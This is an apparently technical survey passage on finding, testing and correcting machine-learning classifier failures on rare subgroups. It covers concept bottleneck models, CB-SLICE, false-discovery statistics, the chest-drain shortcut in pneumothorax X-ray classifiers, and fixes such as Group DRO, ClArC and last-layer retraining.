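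Size is another obstacle. Caruana and colleagues also built a model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. Nobody can check that many terms carefully, so they suggest sorting them by importance. If importance is measured by how much overall performance drops when a term is removed, terms that affect few patients will come last. They also suggest sorting by the largest contribution a term can make for any patient, which is better suited to rare cases.

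### Networks with a sparse final layer

A GAM needs features that are meaningful on their own, which single pixels are not. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) tried to make only the last step of a deep network readable. The final layer of a typical image classifier computes a score for each class by multiplying each number in the embedding (a "deep feature") by a weight and adding the results. Their ResNet-50 used 2,048 deep features to score each of 1,000 classes of photographs, far too many to inspect.

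They kept the earlier layers and retrained the final one with an added penalty:

training loss + λ × [(1 − α)/2 × Σβ² + α × Σ|β|]

The β are the weights, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between its two parts. The part with absolute values pushes many weights to exactly zero. The resulting layer used only 20 to 30 features per class, and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%.

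Wong and colleagues (2021) then found that, for over 30% of the photographs this sparse version misclassified, setting a single deep feature to zero restored the correct answer. Many errors therefore depended on one identifiable feature, but zeroing features isn't a way to correct errors once the model is in use. Choosing which feature to remove requires knowing the right answer, and removing it for every image could cause new errors. The 30% figure also covers all misclassified images, whether common or rare.

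The researchers tested whether people could recognise these features by showing online workers each misclassified photograph with artificial images that strongly activated particular features. The workers, who didn't know the true or predicted class, judged that the feature behind the wrong answer was present in the photograph about 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature. In one case the feature corresponded to red tips, which the network associated with maracas. Wong and colleagues suggest that more training pictures of maracas without red tips might correct the error.

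The method also exposed a fault in a toxic-comment classifier that developers had trained to stop treating mentions of religions and other identity groups as signs of toxicity. Wong and colleagues gave it a sparse final layer, looked at which words activated its features, and found that identity words now counted strongly against toxicity. Adding the word "christianity" to comments that the sparse version had correctly marked as toxic changed its answer to non-toxic 74.4% of the time. With the original final layer, adding it to the same comments changed the answer 62.2% of the time. The attempted repair had therefore created a new group of likely errors, toxic comments that mention a religion, and the researchers found it without group labels.

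A sparse layer may be less helpful for a rare subtype. Training may drop a feature that helps with only a few images, because keeping it adds to the penalty but barely reduces the average loss. The remaining features also have no names, so a person has to guess their meaning from examples.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has names for its intermediate values from the start. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the classifier into two parts:

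predicted concepts ĉ = g(x)

predicted class ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first part, g, predicts concepts that people have chosen and labelled in the training data. The second part, f, predicts the class from those concepts alone. One model graded arthritis in knee X-rays using ten concepts, including bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Another classified photographs of birds into 200 species using 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape.

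There are three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including the mistakes. In joint training, f and g learn together to minimise the class loss plus a weighted concept loss, so g's concepts can be adjusted to help predict the class.

A concept intervention overwrites a predicted concept and recalculates the class. If the model mistakes an image artefact for a bone spur, a radiologist can set "bone spur" to absent and see whether the arthritis grade changes. Experts could use interventions to correct predictions in daily use, and developers can use them to find which concept caused an error. An intervention changes only the model's calculation, so it doesn't show whether the concept causes the disease. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which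 may help predict arthritis even if causing swelling in a patient would not cause arthritis.

Concept labels can hide rare cases. The bird labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the value most common for that species in the training data. If most crows had black wings, they labelled all crows as black-winged. This removes many annotator mistakes, but it also mislabels any crow that has pale wings.

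### Grouping errors by concept with CB-SLICE

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses concept interventions for slice discovery. It describes errors using the concepts from which the classifier calculated its answer, whereas Domino's descriptions come from an auxiliary model. CB-SLICE starts with the validation cases that a concept bottleneck model got wrong and has three steps.

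The first step scores each concept by how much changing it would shift the prediction:

T_i = (1 − ĉ_i) × D(ŷ with c_i = 0 ‖ ŷ) + ĉ_i × D(ŷ with c_i = 1 ‖ ŷ)

Here ĉ_i is the predicted probability that concept i is present, and ŷ is the original list of class probabilities. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one list of probabilities differs from another. For lists p and q, it is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the classes.

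Suppose the model wrongly gives a landbird a 70% probability of being a waterbird. It also gives the concept "medium size" a probability of 0.8, which it rounds to 1 before predicting the class. Setting the concept to 1 therefore changes nothing, and D is 0. Setting it to 0 lowers the probability of a waterbird to 30%, and D is 0.34. The score is 0.2 × 0.34 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.068. If setting another concept with the same probability to 0 lowered the probability of a waterbird only to 65%, that concept's score would be about 0.001.

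CB-SLICE averages these scores over the misclassified cases of each true class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class. A drawback of the weighting is that a concept the model predicts wrongly with high confidence can rank low. If the model had predicted "medium size" with 99% confidence, the score would have been only 0.003.

The second step clusters the errors by converting the probabilities of the selected concepts to log-odds and fitting a mixture model, much as Domino does with embeddings. Two extra terms in the loss favour clusters whose members have the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts. For example, a cluster might consist of small birds that the model classified as medium-sized.

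The third step is to identify the concepts that define each cluster. CB-SLICE changes one concept at a time and measures how much this shifts a case's probability of belonging to its cluster. The cluster's description lists the concepts with the largest average shift and whether the model predicted each one to be present or absent. Comparing these predictions with the concept labels shows which concepts the model predicted incorrectly.

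### Results on four data sets

Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four collections with known weak groups:

- Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds. The weak groups are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.
- CelebA contains portraits, and the model predicts the person's sex. The weak groups are blond men and women with heavy makeup.
- MetaShift contains mostly indoor cats and outdoor dogs. The weak groups are outdoor cats and indoor dogs.
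- MNIST-Sum shows two handwritten digits, and the model predicts their sum. The weak groups are pairs of 1s without the red colour that usually marks them, and pairs of 2s, which are rare.

For each weak group, they took the discovered slice that matched it best and calculated precision-at-10 and purity, the share of the whole slice that belonged to the group. The table gives precision first and purity second, for sequentially trained models:

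| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.09 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.17 / 0.09 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.20 |
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.95 / 0.90 |

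CB-SLICE had the highest purity throughout. It also had the highest precision on every collection except MetaShift, where GEORGE tied with it. With jointly trained models on Waterbirds, CB-SLICE's precision was 0.83, compared with 0.62 for Domino, and its purity was 0.76, compared with 0.24.

Part of the difference in purity comes from the set-up. CB-SLICE clusters only errors, while the other methods also include correct predictions. The jointly trained Waterbirds model made about 95 errors on 3,696 validation images. About 30 were landbirds on water and 16 were waterbirds on land, so a random selection of its errors would have an average purity of about 0.24, the same as that of Domino's slices. Domino also had only four clusters, a number set by a standard criterion, while CB-SLICE had ten. Four clusters would average 924 images each, but the larger weak group had only 155. A fairer comparison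 would give Domino the same errors and the same number of clusters.

The bottleneck models also made more mistakes than an ordinary network on some of the rare groups. For waterbirds on land, the ordinary network was right 75.0% of the time, the jointly trained bottleneck model 63.6% and the sequential one 47.7%, although there were only 44 such images. Some of the errors that CB-SLICE explains may therefore come from the bottleneck itself, and a developer who plans to use an ordinary network can't assume it makes the same ones.

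### Misread concepts and rare combinations

CB-SLICE can distinguish errors that occur because the model mispredicts a concept from errors with another cause that look the same in the final answer. For some pairs of 3s in MNIST-Sum, the model classified the right-hand digit as a 2 and output 5 instead of 6. The natural correction is to train the part of the model that predicts concepts on more 3s of the kind it confuses with 2s.

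In one slice of Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues found landbirds that the model had classified as waterbirds after misreading their size as medium. About 94% of birds labeled medium-sized were waterbirds. Domino's descriptions of similar errors pointed to the water background, but the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone could not explain the failure. However, if the birds' concept labels also came from a majority vote within each species, some of these apparent misreadings could be correct for birds whose size is unusual for their species.

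In the other kind of failure, the model predicts every important concept correctly, but the combination of concepts was rare in its training data. One CelebA slice consisted of blond men without a big nose, whom the model classified as women. This combination occurred in about 1.5% of the pictures of men, compared with about 22% of the pictures of women. Correcting the concepts can't help, because they are already right. Instead, the second part of the model has to be trained on more examples of the combination, or with more weight on the existing ones.

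The same thing happened with pairs of 1s that weren't red. The training data had 25 of them, against 225 red pairs. Neither bottleneck model got any of the uncoloured pairs right, even though each digit was common in other pairs and the model could read both.

More examples may not always be enough. Konforti and colleagues predicted the class from the concepts with a single linear layer, which adds up separate contributions like a GAM without pair terms and so can't represent every interaction. Some rare combinations might need an extra term or a more flexible model in place of the linear layer, which would make predictions harder to interpret. They diagnosed errors but didn't test whether either correction reduces them.

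### Missing concepts and information leakage

CB-SLICE can only identify concepts already on the list. For Waterbirds, the researchers added four background concepts, including "lake" and "forest", to the 112 that describe the bird. For MNIST-Sum, they added "red". The shortcuts they hoped to find were therefore among the possible answers from the start. If a pneumothorax model had no concept for chest drains, CB-SLICE could not identify a missing drain as the cause of an error.

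Labelling a complete list of concepts by hand takes a lot of work. Konforti and colleagues had CLIP label the MetaShift images instead, but this reintroduces the dependence on an auxiliary model that CB-SLICE is meant to avoid. They also rank slices by how informative they are, which gives less weight to very small slices and could push a rare failure down the list.

Even with a good list, the named concepts may not fully determine the prediction. Many bottleneck models pass on a number for each concept instead of a plain yes or no. Training requires that number to predict the concept but doesn't prevent it from carrying other information, which researchers call information leakage. For example, two images might both count as "bone spur present", while the exact values also encode something about the rest of the knee.

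In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) measured how large the effect can be. They trained models to recognise an object's shape from concepts that gave little information about it. Two kinds of model that passed on only definite concept values were right 24% of the time. An ordinary concept bottleneck model was right 99.9% of the time, so most of its accuracy came from information that the concept labels didn't contain. Adding a strong penalty for this extra information reduced accuracy to 25%.

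Leakage also makes interventions less reliable, because overwriting a concept's number erases any other information that number carried. In some tests, correcting several concepts increased the ordinary model's errors. A related weakness is that many bottleneck models treat each possible value of a concept such as colour as a separate yes-or-no question. In a small artificial example, this led the model to predict the most frequent value too often, especially when the true value was rare and similar to it.

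Konforti and colleagues rounded each concept to 0 or 1 to limit how much extra information leaks through, but rounding doesn't ensure that the model reads a concept from the right part of the image. Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) give an example in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, using a bottleneck model that passes on unrounded values. When they covered the parts of a hummingbird that several concepts described, the model's scores for some of those concepts went up. Two of the four concepts shown were now wrong, yet the model still named the correct species.

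## Testing whether a suspected weakness is real and what causes it

Some of the groups found by a search for error slices are ordinary groups that happened to contain many errors in the data searched, and real weaknesses can have different causes. Before changing the classifier, a developer needs to measure the suspected group's error rate on new cases and then find out what causes the errors.

### False discoveries

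Suppose a search examines 200 independent groups of 20 cases each, and the classifier's true accuracy is 90% on every one of them. A group will have two errors on average. The chance that a particular group has six or more is:

1 − Σ C(20, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(20−k) ≈ 1.1%, where k runs from 0 to 5

Among 200 groups of 20 cases each, about two will reach six errors by chance, and there is a 90% chance that at least one will. The search would report an accuracy of 70% or less for these groups, although the classifier's underlying accuracy is the same on them as on the others. Rechecking the same 20 cases would not expose the mistake, because the classifier did make those errors. On 20 new cases, such a group would average two errors and have only a 1.1% chance of reaching six again.

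A small fresh sample can also clear a group that really is weak:

| True accuracy on the group | Chance of 6 or more errors in 20 fresh cases | Chance of 16 or more errors in 100 fresh cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (no weakness) | 1.1% | 4% |
| 80% | 20% | 87% |
| 70% | 58% | over 99% |
| 60% | 87% | over 99% |

Even when a weakness is real, the search tends to exaggerate it, because a group is more likely to stand out when chance has added to its errors. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, split 160 test questions for a language model into two halves, one for finding patterns and one for checking them. The largest pattern was that the model failed more often on questions requiring extra table lookups. The gap in error rates was 67 percentage points in the first half and 48 in the second. (Three of the five smaller gaps that JANUS, their checking procedure, confirmed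 were larger in the second half, so a gap doesn't always shrink.)

Repantis and colleagues also simulated data with no real patterns to see how often JANUS would report one anyway. With 41 candidate properties, it selected at least one in 23.0% of simulations. Requiring a gap of at least ten points in the same direction on the second half reduced this to 8.5%. With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for testing many candidates, the rate was 4.6% before the same check and 1.4% after it. But with only 55 to 80 examples in each half, JANUS confirmed a real 15-point gap in fewer than 10% of simulations. Reaching about 80% required a gap of at least 36 points. Finding no weak groups in a small test set is therefore only weak evidence that the classifier has none.

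*Context-Aware Testing* (2024) describes the same trade-off in general terms. Stricter corrections for the number of groups tested prevent more false discoveries but miss more real weaknesses. A developer can ease the problem by searching widely for weak groups in one part of the data and testing only a few of them on the rest. *SubROC* (2025) automates this for tabular data. It compares each selected group with 1,000 random sets of cases not used in the search, matched to the group's size and mix of classes, so a group can't look weak just because it contains more of one class.

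### Whether people describe the weakness correctly

For images, testing a suspected weakness on new data also requires a description of the group, because someone has to decide which new images belong to it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can correctly describe a discovered slice. They trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They then prepared 60 slices, 20 each from Domino, PlaneSpot and a baseline that picked misclassified images at random.

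Fifteen computer science students, all with some training in machine learning, each examined 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they saw up to 20 images with the errors marked, described a group on which the network did badly, and selected the images that matched it. Three students examined each slice, for a total of 180 descriptions.

To check a description, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the same object by how well they matched the description, then confirmed up to 40 matches by eye. They counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on 100 typical photographs of the object. They found enough matching images to check 136 of the descriptions, and 70 of those (51%) were correct.

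| Source of the slices | Correct descriptions | Average number of images, out of 20, that fitted the description |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot's slices were as easy to describe as Domino's, but about half of the descriptions were wrong. Across both algorithms' slices, the number of images that fitted a description had almost no correlation with whether the description was correct. Even among descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, only 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of these slices.

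Slice discovery algorithms can point to a weakness that isn't real. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms look for errors. Suppose a collection has 200 photographs of broccoli on pizza, and the network misses the broccoli in 40 of them, which is its usual error rate. An algorithm can put 15 of those 40 in a slice with five other photographs. "Broccoli on pizza" then describes the slice accurately, even though the network does no worse on such photographs than it usually does. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore uses slice discovery only to suggest descriptions, and tests each one on all the cases that fit it.

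The students also disagreed with each other. For 75% of the 40 slices from the two algorithms, their three descriptions did not all refer to the same group, and for 30% all three referred to different groups. A developer working alone would have seen only one of these descriptions.

This was a small study of students looking at ordinary photographs, and radiologists might describe X-rays more accurately. There appears to be no published replication. The check was also lenient because the matching images came from the same test set that the algorithms searched, and could include some of the errors that prompted the description. Using CLIP to find the matches may have favoured Domino, which also relies on CLIP. The study excluded 44 descriptions because too few images matched them, so it provides the least evidence about the rarest groups.

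A stricter fresh-sample test would work as follows:

1. Write a description precise enough for two people to sort cases by it in the same way.
2. Decide in advance how large a gap would matter and how many cases are needed to detect it.
3. Have someone who can't see the classifier's predictions collect fresh cases that fit the description.
4. Compare the error rate on these cases with the rate on other fresh cases, and give a confidence interval for the gap.

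### Telling the causes apart

A description can pass this test without identifying the cause. In the study by Repantis and colleagues, five of the six confirmed patterns involved the same long chains of lookups. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. If a classifier does badly on elderly patients, and more of the women in the data are elderly, comparing results by sex will make it look as if the problem is with women.

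They divide the errors on a group into three parts:

expected squared error = squared bias + variance + irreducible error

Bias is the difference between the best possible prediction from the input and the model's average prediction over many possible training sets. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. Irreducible error remains even with the best possible prediction. If 70% of patients with a certain scan have the disease, the best prediction is 0.7, and its expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. More training examples from the group can reduce bias and variance, but not irreducible error.

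| Possible cause | Test | Result that would rule it out | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Experts relabel a sample without seeing the old labels or the predictions | The new labels nearly always match the old ones | Correct the labels, or predict a different outcome |
| Information missing from the input | Experts classify cases from the same input, and a better source provides the right answers | The experts are usually right where the classifier is wrong | Add another input, such as a second type of scan |
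| Real ambiguity | Several experts classify each case separately, using everything known about it | The experts agree | Redefine the classes, or allow the answer "uncertain" |
| A shortcut | Add or remove the suspected feature and leave the rest of the input alone | The predictions hardly change | Train on data in which the feature no longer predicts the class |
| Too few training examples | Add training cases from the group | The error rate on the group stays level | Collect more cases of this kind |

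The labels should be checked first, because every other test relies on them. The sample for relabelling should mix errors with correct predictions. If experts review only the errors of a two-class classifier, every label they change turns an error into a correct answer, so measured accuracy can only rise. Test and training labels need separate checks, because wrong test labels can create an apparent weakness, while wrong training labels can cause a real one. In the bone and joint X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, the original labels marked only 60% of the images with degenerative joint disease as abnormal.

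Wrong training labels do more harm when the model can recognise the group they affect. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers relabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative. When the two groups were easy to tell apart, performance fell mainly on the mislabelled group. It didn't fall significantly when they were hard to tell apart, apparently because the model learned the right pattern from the other group.

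Relabelling can't detect a label that is accurate but measures the wrong thing. A well-known American system predicted patients' healthcare costs as a substitute for their healthcare needs, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom hospitals had spent less. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many examples a small network would need to learn the patterns in each group's data. When patients were labelled high-risk by total cost, the estimates for Black and White patients differed by a factor of about 1.4. When the label was the number of active chronic conditions, the estimates did not differ significantly. The method identified the better label using data from 1,024 patients, but the researchers already knew which label was faulty.

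**Missing information and ambiguity** both cause errors that no classifier using the same input can avoid. A developer can tell them apart by giving the experts more information about the same case. If they disagree about an X-ray but agree once they see a CT scan, the X-ray lacked the information they needed. If they still disagree, the boundary between the classes is unclear.

Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026, *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*) checked X-rays of emergency and intensive-care patients lying on their backs against CT scans. Unaided specialists found 65.6% of the collapsed lungs and a commercial program found 61.0%, so many of the program's misses are probably due to the limits of the X-ray. The program found 97.4% of the large collapses but only 44.9% of the small ones.

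Even when experts fail too, the information may still be present, since a network may detect patterns that people can't see. Researchers can also be too quick to blame missing information. Petersen and colleagues discuss a study in which chest X-ray classifiers detected pneumothorax less well in women than in men, even after training only on women. They suggest that breast tissue may obscure the image. But as described earlier, *Slicing Through Bias* later traced much of the sex gap in pneumothorax detection to chest drains.

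Testing for a **shortcut** requires an experiment that changes one feature at a time, but image-editing programs often change others too. A program trained on ordinary X-rays may erase the chest drain along with the collapsed lung, because the two usually occur together. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor et al., 2023) addresses this with two masks, one marking the area to change and the other the area to preserve. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios et al., 2023) instead edits the suspected shortcut itself, for example by removing a pacemaker from an X-ray, and measures how the prediction changes.

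Tests that edit images need a control, because a classifier may react to traces of the editing. In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026), readers who did not know which program had edited each X-ray accepted 82.1% of RadEdit's edits and 93.3% of a newer program's. As a control, a developer can run the same edited images through a second classifier that is unlikely to use the suspected shortcut, or edit an irrelevant part of the image.

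**A shortage of examples** is often the easiest cause to suspect, but testing it usually takes the longest. The developer trains the classifier with, say, 100, 200 and 400 cases from the group and plots the error rate. A falling curve suggests that more cases would help, while a flat one suggests that they wouldn't, at least with the same model and inputs. The developer can get an early indication without collecting new cases by leaving out some of the existing ones, as in the dolphin picture experiment described earlier.

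A classifier trained on extra examples of the suspected weakness should be compared with one trained on the same number of extra ordinary cases, because more data of any kind can help, as it did when Chen and colleagues tested HiBug2. For a concept bottleneck model, comparing the predicted concepts with their labels also helps show whether to collect more examples of a concept the model predicts wrongly or of a rare combination of concepts.

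Several causes can act together, so ruling one out doesn't confirm another. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) advises developers to investigate the cause before applying a correction to a particular group. Otherwise they may spend months collecting images that lack the necessary information.

### Applying the tests to chest drains

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured the performance gap between drained and undrained pneumothoraces on the same test set in which a radiologist had noticed it, so it needed checking on other data. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* tests for the gap on a separate collection of X-rays, using CheXNet, a network of the same design. CheXNet did poorly on pneumothoraces of every size when no chest tube was present, and noticeably better when one was.

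In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) tested a model trained partly on labels taken from radiology reports. It had an AUC of 0.767 with a tube and 0.601 without one. Wrong test labels and differences in pneumothorax size don't explain this gap. The team checked each image for a pneumothorax and recorded its size and any tubes. Of the patients with a pneumothorax on one side, about 40% had one less than 1 cm wide, whether or not they had a tube. Pneumothoraces over 2 cm were slightly more common without a tube (32%, against 28% with one).

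On the same X-rays, a later model from Rueckel and colleagues reached 0.831 without a tube and 0.892 with one, so missing information and ambiguity in the images can't account for the earlier model's score of 0.601. The later model's developers trained it on images in which people had outlined every pneumothorax. They also added data from more hospitals and dropped the positive labels taken from reports, so the outlines may not explain all of the improvement.

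RadEdit provides the most direct evidence of a shortcut. Pérez-García and colleagues took X-rays that showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and removed only the pneumothorax. One classifier was right on 93.3% of the original test images but only 17.9% of the edited ones, because it still reported a pneumothorax in most of them. A second classifier, trained to outline both pneumothoraces and drains, fell from 93.7% to 81.7%. If about 18% of the edits were faulty, as in the later reader study, they could explain the second classifier's drop but not the first's. The original test set had only 16 images with a drain and no pneumothorax, while editing produced more than 600.

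That experiment measured false alarms in patients who still have a drain, but missing a pneumothorax in a patient who has never had a drain is more dangerous. A developer could test for this error directly by erasing the drain from images of detected pneumothoraces and counting how many the classifier then misses.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, tested both errors together by comparing patients who had a pneumothorax but no drain with patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. A standard network had an AUC of 0.23 on these cases, meaning it usually gave the lower score to the patient with the pneumothorax. They then adjusted its scores separately for patients with and without a drain, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups. For example, if 75% of patients with a drain and 25% of those without one have a pneumothorax, a score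 of 0.6 for a patient with a drain falls to 0.33, and a score of 0.4 for a patient without one rises to 0.67.

The AUC rose to 0.73. On cases where the drain pointed to the right answer, it fell from 0.995 to 0.73. Because this adjustment preserves the order of patients within each of the two sets, the network must already have detected signs of the disease, but the drain outweighed them. The test set had only 100 images, and the researchers had selected the training data to contain the shortcut.

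A shortage of undrained cases is harder to rule out as a cause. None of these studies added such cases while keeping everything else the same, and the shortage is also part of why the shortcut works in training. The evidence therefore favours corrections that weaken the link between drains and the diagnosis, such as adding undrained cases, over a new type of scan.

A drain shortcut doesn't explain the errors of every pneumothorax classifier. The commercial program that Nakamura and colleagues tested detected 34 of 50 pneumothoraces with a drain (68%) and 42 of 64 without one (66%). Its main weakness was small pneumothoraces, many of which specialists also miss on X-rays, so removing a drain shortcut would probably improve it little.

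## Correcting the classifier

Once a developer knows why a classifier fails on a rare group, there are four things to change: the training data, the quantity that training minimises, the network's internal representation of an input, or the final layer that turns this representation into a prediction. (An additive model is simpler to correct, because the developer can redraw a curve by hand.)

Most of the methods in this section deal with shortcuts. Two classes and one shortcut make four groups, since each class has cases with and without the shortcut. The rare groups are those in which the shortcut points to the wrong class, such as pneumothoraces without a chest drain.

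### Changing the training data

The most direct correction is to collect more training cases from the rare group. Finding them by sampling patients at random is slow, as it is for test cases. Searching patient records is much faster, provided the records mention the feature that defines the group. Part of any gain may come from having more data, as in HiBug2's repair test.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD, generates the missing cases instead. It works as follows:

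1. For each training image, a program makes a small, realistic change that flips the classifier's prediction.
2. A teacher who knows the subject compares the two images and judges whether the true class has changed.
3. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The developer retrains the classifier on the enlarged data, and can then repeat the process.

In the watermarked portraits described earlier, one counterfactual made the watermark bolder and left the person unsmiling. A teacher would still label the person unsmiling, so the image would become a training example of the kind the data lacked, an unsmiling person with a bold watermark. Nobody has to identify the shortcut in advance, and the method can work even if the original data contain no examples of the rare group.

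The validation data usually contain the same shortcut, so validation accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop. CFKD uses a different measure:

feedback accuracy = counterfactuals in which the teacher agrees that the class changed / all counterfactuals

Bender and colleagues tested whether the teacher's judgement matters or whether any extra images would help as much. On synthetic pictures of squares, CFKD raised average group accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5%. Adding generated images without regard to the classifier's weaknesses raised it only to 54.9%, and made no difference on three of the other four data sets. In a further test with a weaker shortcut, a human teacher improved the classifier, but a teacher that answered at random reduced its accuracy to chance.

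CFKD also depends heavily on the program that makes the counterfactuals. When Bender and colleagues tried three older programs instead, two brought no improvement on the squares, and two lowered accuracy on tissue images.

### Changing the training objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which a small group contributes little. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), a standard method since 2020, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

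minimise (largest L_g over all groups g)

Training on only the worst group at each step is unstable, so in practice the algorithm gives every group a weight w_g and updates it repeatedly:

total loss = Σ w_g × L_g

w_g ← w_g × exp(η × L_g), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

The setting η controls how fast the weights change. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 2.0, one update with η = 0.5 gives them weights of 0.28 and 0.72. The group with the higher loss now counts more toward the total, however few members it has.

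Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises the rare cases. Their training loss then falls almost to zero and their weight stops growing, although the network still fails on new cases of the same kind. Developers therefore combine Group DRO with strong limits on the size of the parameters and stop training early. They can also add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of cases in the group. With C = 1, this adds 0.35 for a group of 8 and 0.05 for a group of 392. Group DRO needs a group label for every training and validation case.

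Another way to change the objective is to penalise the network for responding to the shortcut. RR-ClArC, introduced in 2024, first locates the shortcut in the embedding. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

v = average embedding of cases with the shortcut − average embedding of cases without it

All these cases should come from the same class, because otherwise v would also reflect the difference between the classes. Researchers call v a concept activation vector. Training then continues with an extra term:

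total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (∇f(a) · v)²

The gradient ∇f(a) describes how the class score f changes when the embedding a changes slightly. The penalty is 9λ if the pneumothorax score rises at a rate of 3 along the chest drain direction, and zero if the score doesn't change along it. The network can still use everything else in the image. RR-ClArC needs group labels for only a representative sample, but the sample has to include enough rare cases to estimate v.

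### Changing the internal representation

P-ClArC, a related method from 2022, removes the shortcut from the embedding instead of penalising its use. With v scaled to length 1, it replaces each embedding a with:

a′ = a − v × (v · (a − z))

Here z is the average embedding of cases without the shortcut. Suppose the embedding of a patient with a drain measures 5 along v, and the average for patients without one is 1. After the replacement, every patient's embedding measures 1 along v, so the later layers can no longer use this direction to tell the two groups apart. Developers often retrain the later layers briefly but keep the earlier ones fixed, because if the earlier layers were retrained, they could learn to encode the drain along another direction.

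P-ClArC applies the replacement to every image and every class. If signs of a collapsed lung lie partly along v, it removes some of them too. It can also discard useful evidence when a feature is a shortcut for one class but a legitimate clue to another.

A single direction may be too crude when the embedding mixes many features together. SHIFT, short for sparse human-interpretable feature trimming, first separates them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites an embedding x as a longer list of features s, most of which are zero for any one input, and then reconstructs the embedding from them:

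s = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂s + b₂

training loss = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ × Σ s_i

The first term of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps the number of active features low. A person then examines the features that most affect the classifier, decides which are irrelevant to the task, and sets those to zero.

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) uses a benchmark based on SHIFT. In one of its tasks, a classifier learns to predict people's professions from text in which profession and gender are correlated. The benchmark then sets the features that encode gender to zero and measures accuracy on balanced data.

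Sparse autoencoders have two weaknesses. In a standard autoencoder with about 4,000 features, roughly 20% never became active. And two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often learn different features, so a reviewer might find a clean feature for a shortcut in one and not in the other. A new training method nearly eliminated the inactive features and made the rest more consistent. It also improved the removal of shortcuts in a small language model, though in a larger model standard training did slightly better when very few features were active. The shortcut in these tests was gender, which has plenty of examples. An autoencoder would have much less data for learning a separate feature for a rare subtype.

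### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) assumes that the network has already learned to detect the real signs of the class and merely gives the shortcut too much weight. It leaves the embeddings unchanged and retrains only the last layer, on data with the same number of cases from each group:

minimise over W: Σ over groups g of (1/m) × Σ over the m cases in g of loss(W·a_i, y_i)

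Here a_i is the embedding of case i, y_i is its class, and W holds the weights of the last layer. In these balanced data, the shortcut no longer predicts the class.

The assumption is plausible for chest drains. As described earlier, adjusting a network's scores for whether a drain was present showed that the network had detected signs of the disease and that the drain had outweighed them. But retraining the last layer can't help if the embedding contains no information about a rare subtype.

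DFR takes little computation, but the smallest group limits how many cases it can use. With eight rare cases and four groups, only 32 images are left for retraining. The images should also be new to the network, because if it has already fitted them perfectly, the loss is close to zero and the last layer barely changes.

### From finding to correction with LADDER

Group DRO and DFR need group labels, which a developer who has just discovered a weakness won't have. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, automated the whole process, from finding the weakness to retraining the last layer:

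1. Fit a linear map from the classifier's embeddings to those of a model trained on images and text, such as CLIP.
2. For each class, subtract the average mapped embedding of the misclassified images from that of the correctly classified ones.
3. Retrieve the 100 or 200 sentences from captions or medical reports that lie closest to this difference.
4. Ask a language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) what the sentences have in common, and have it write test sentences for each suggestion.
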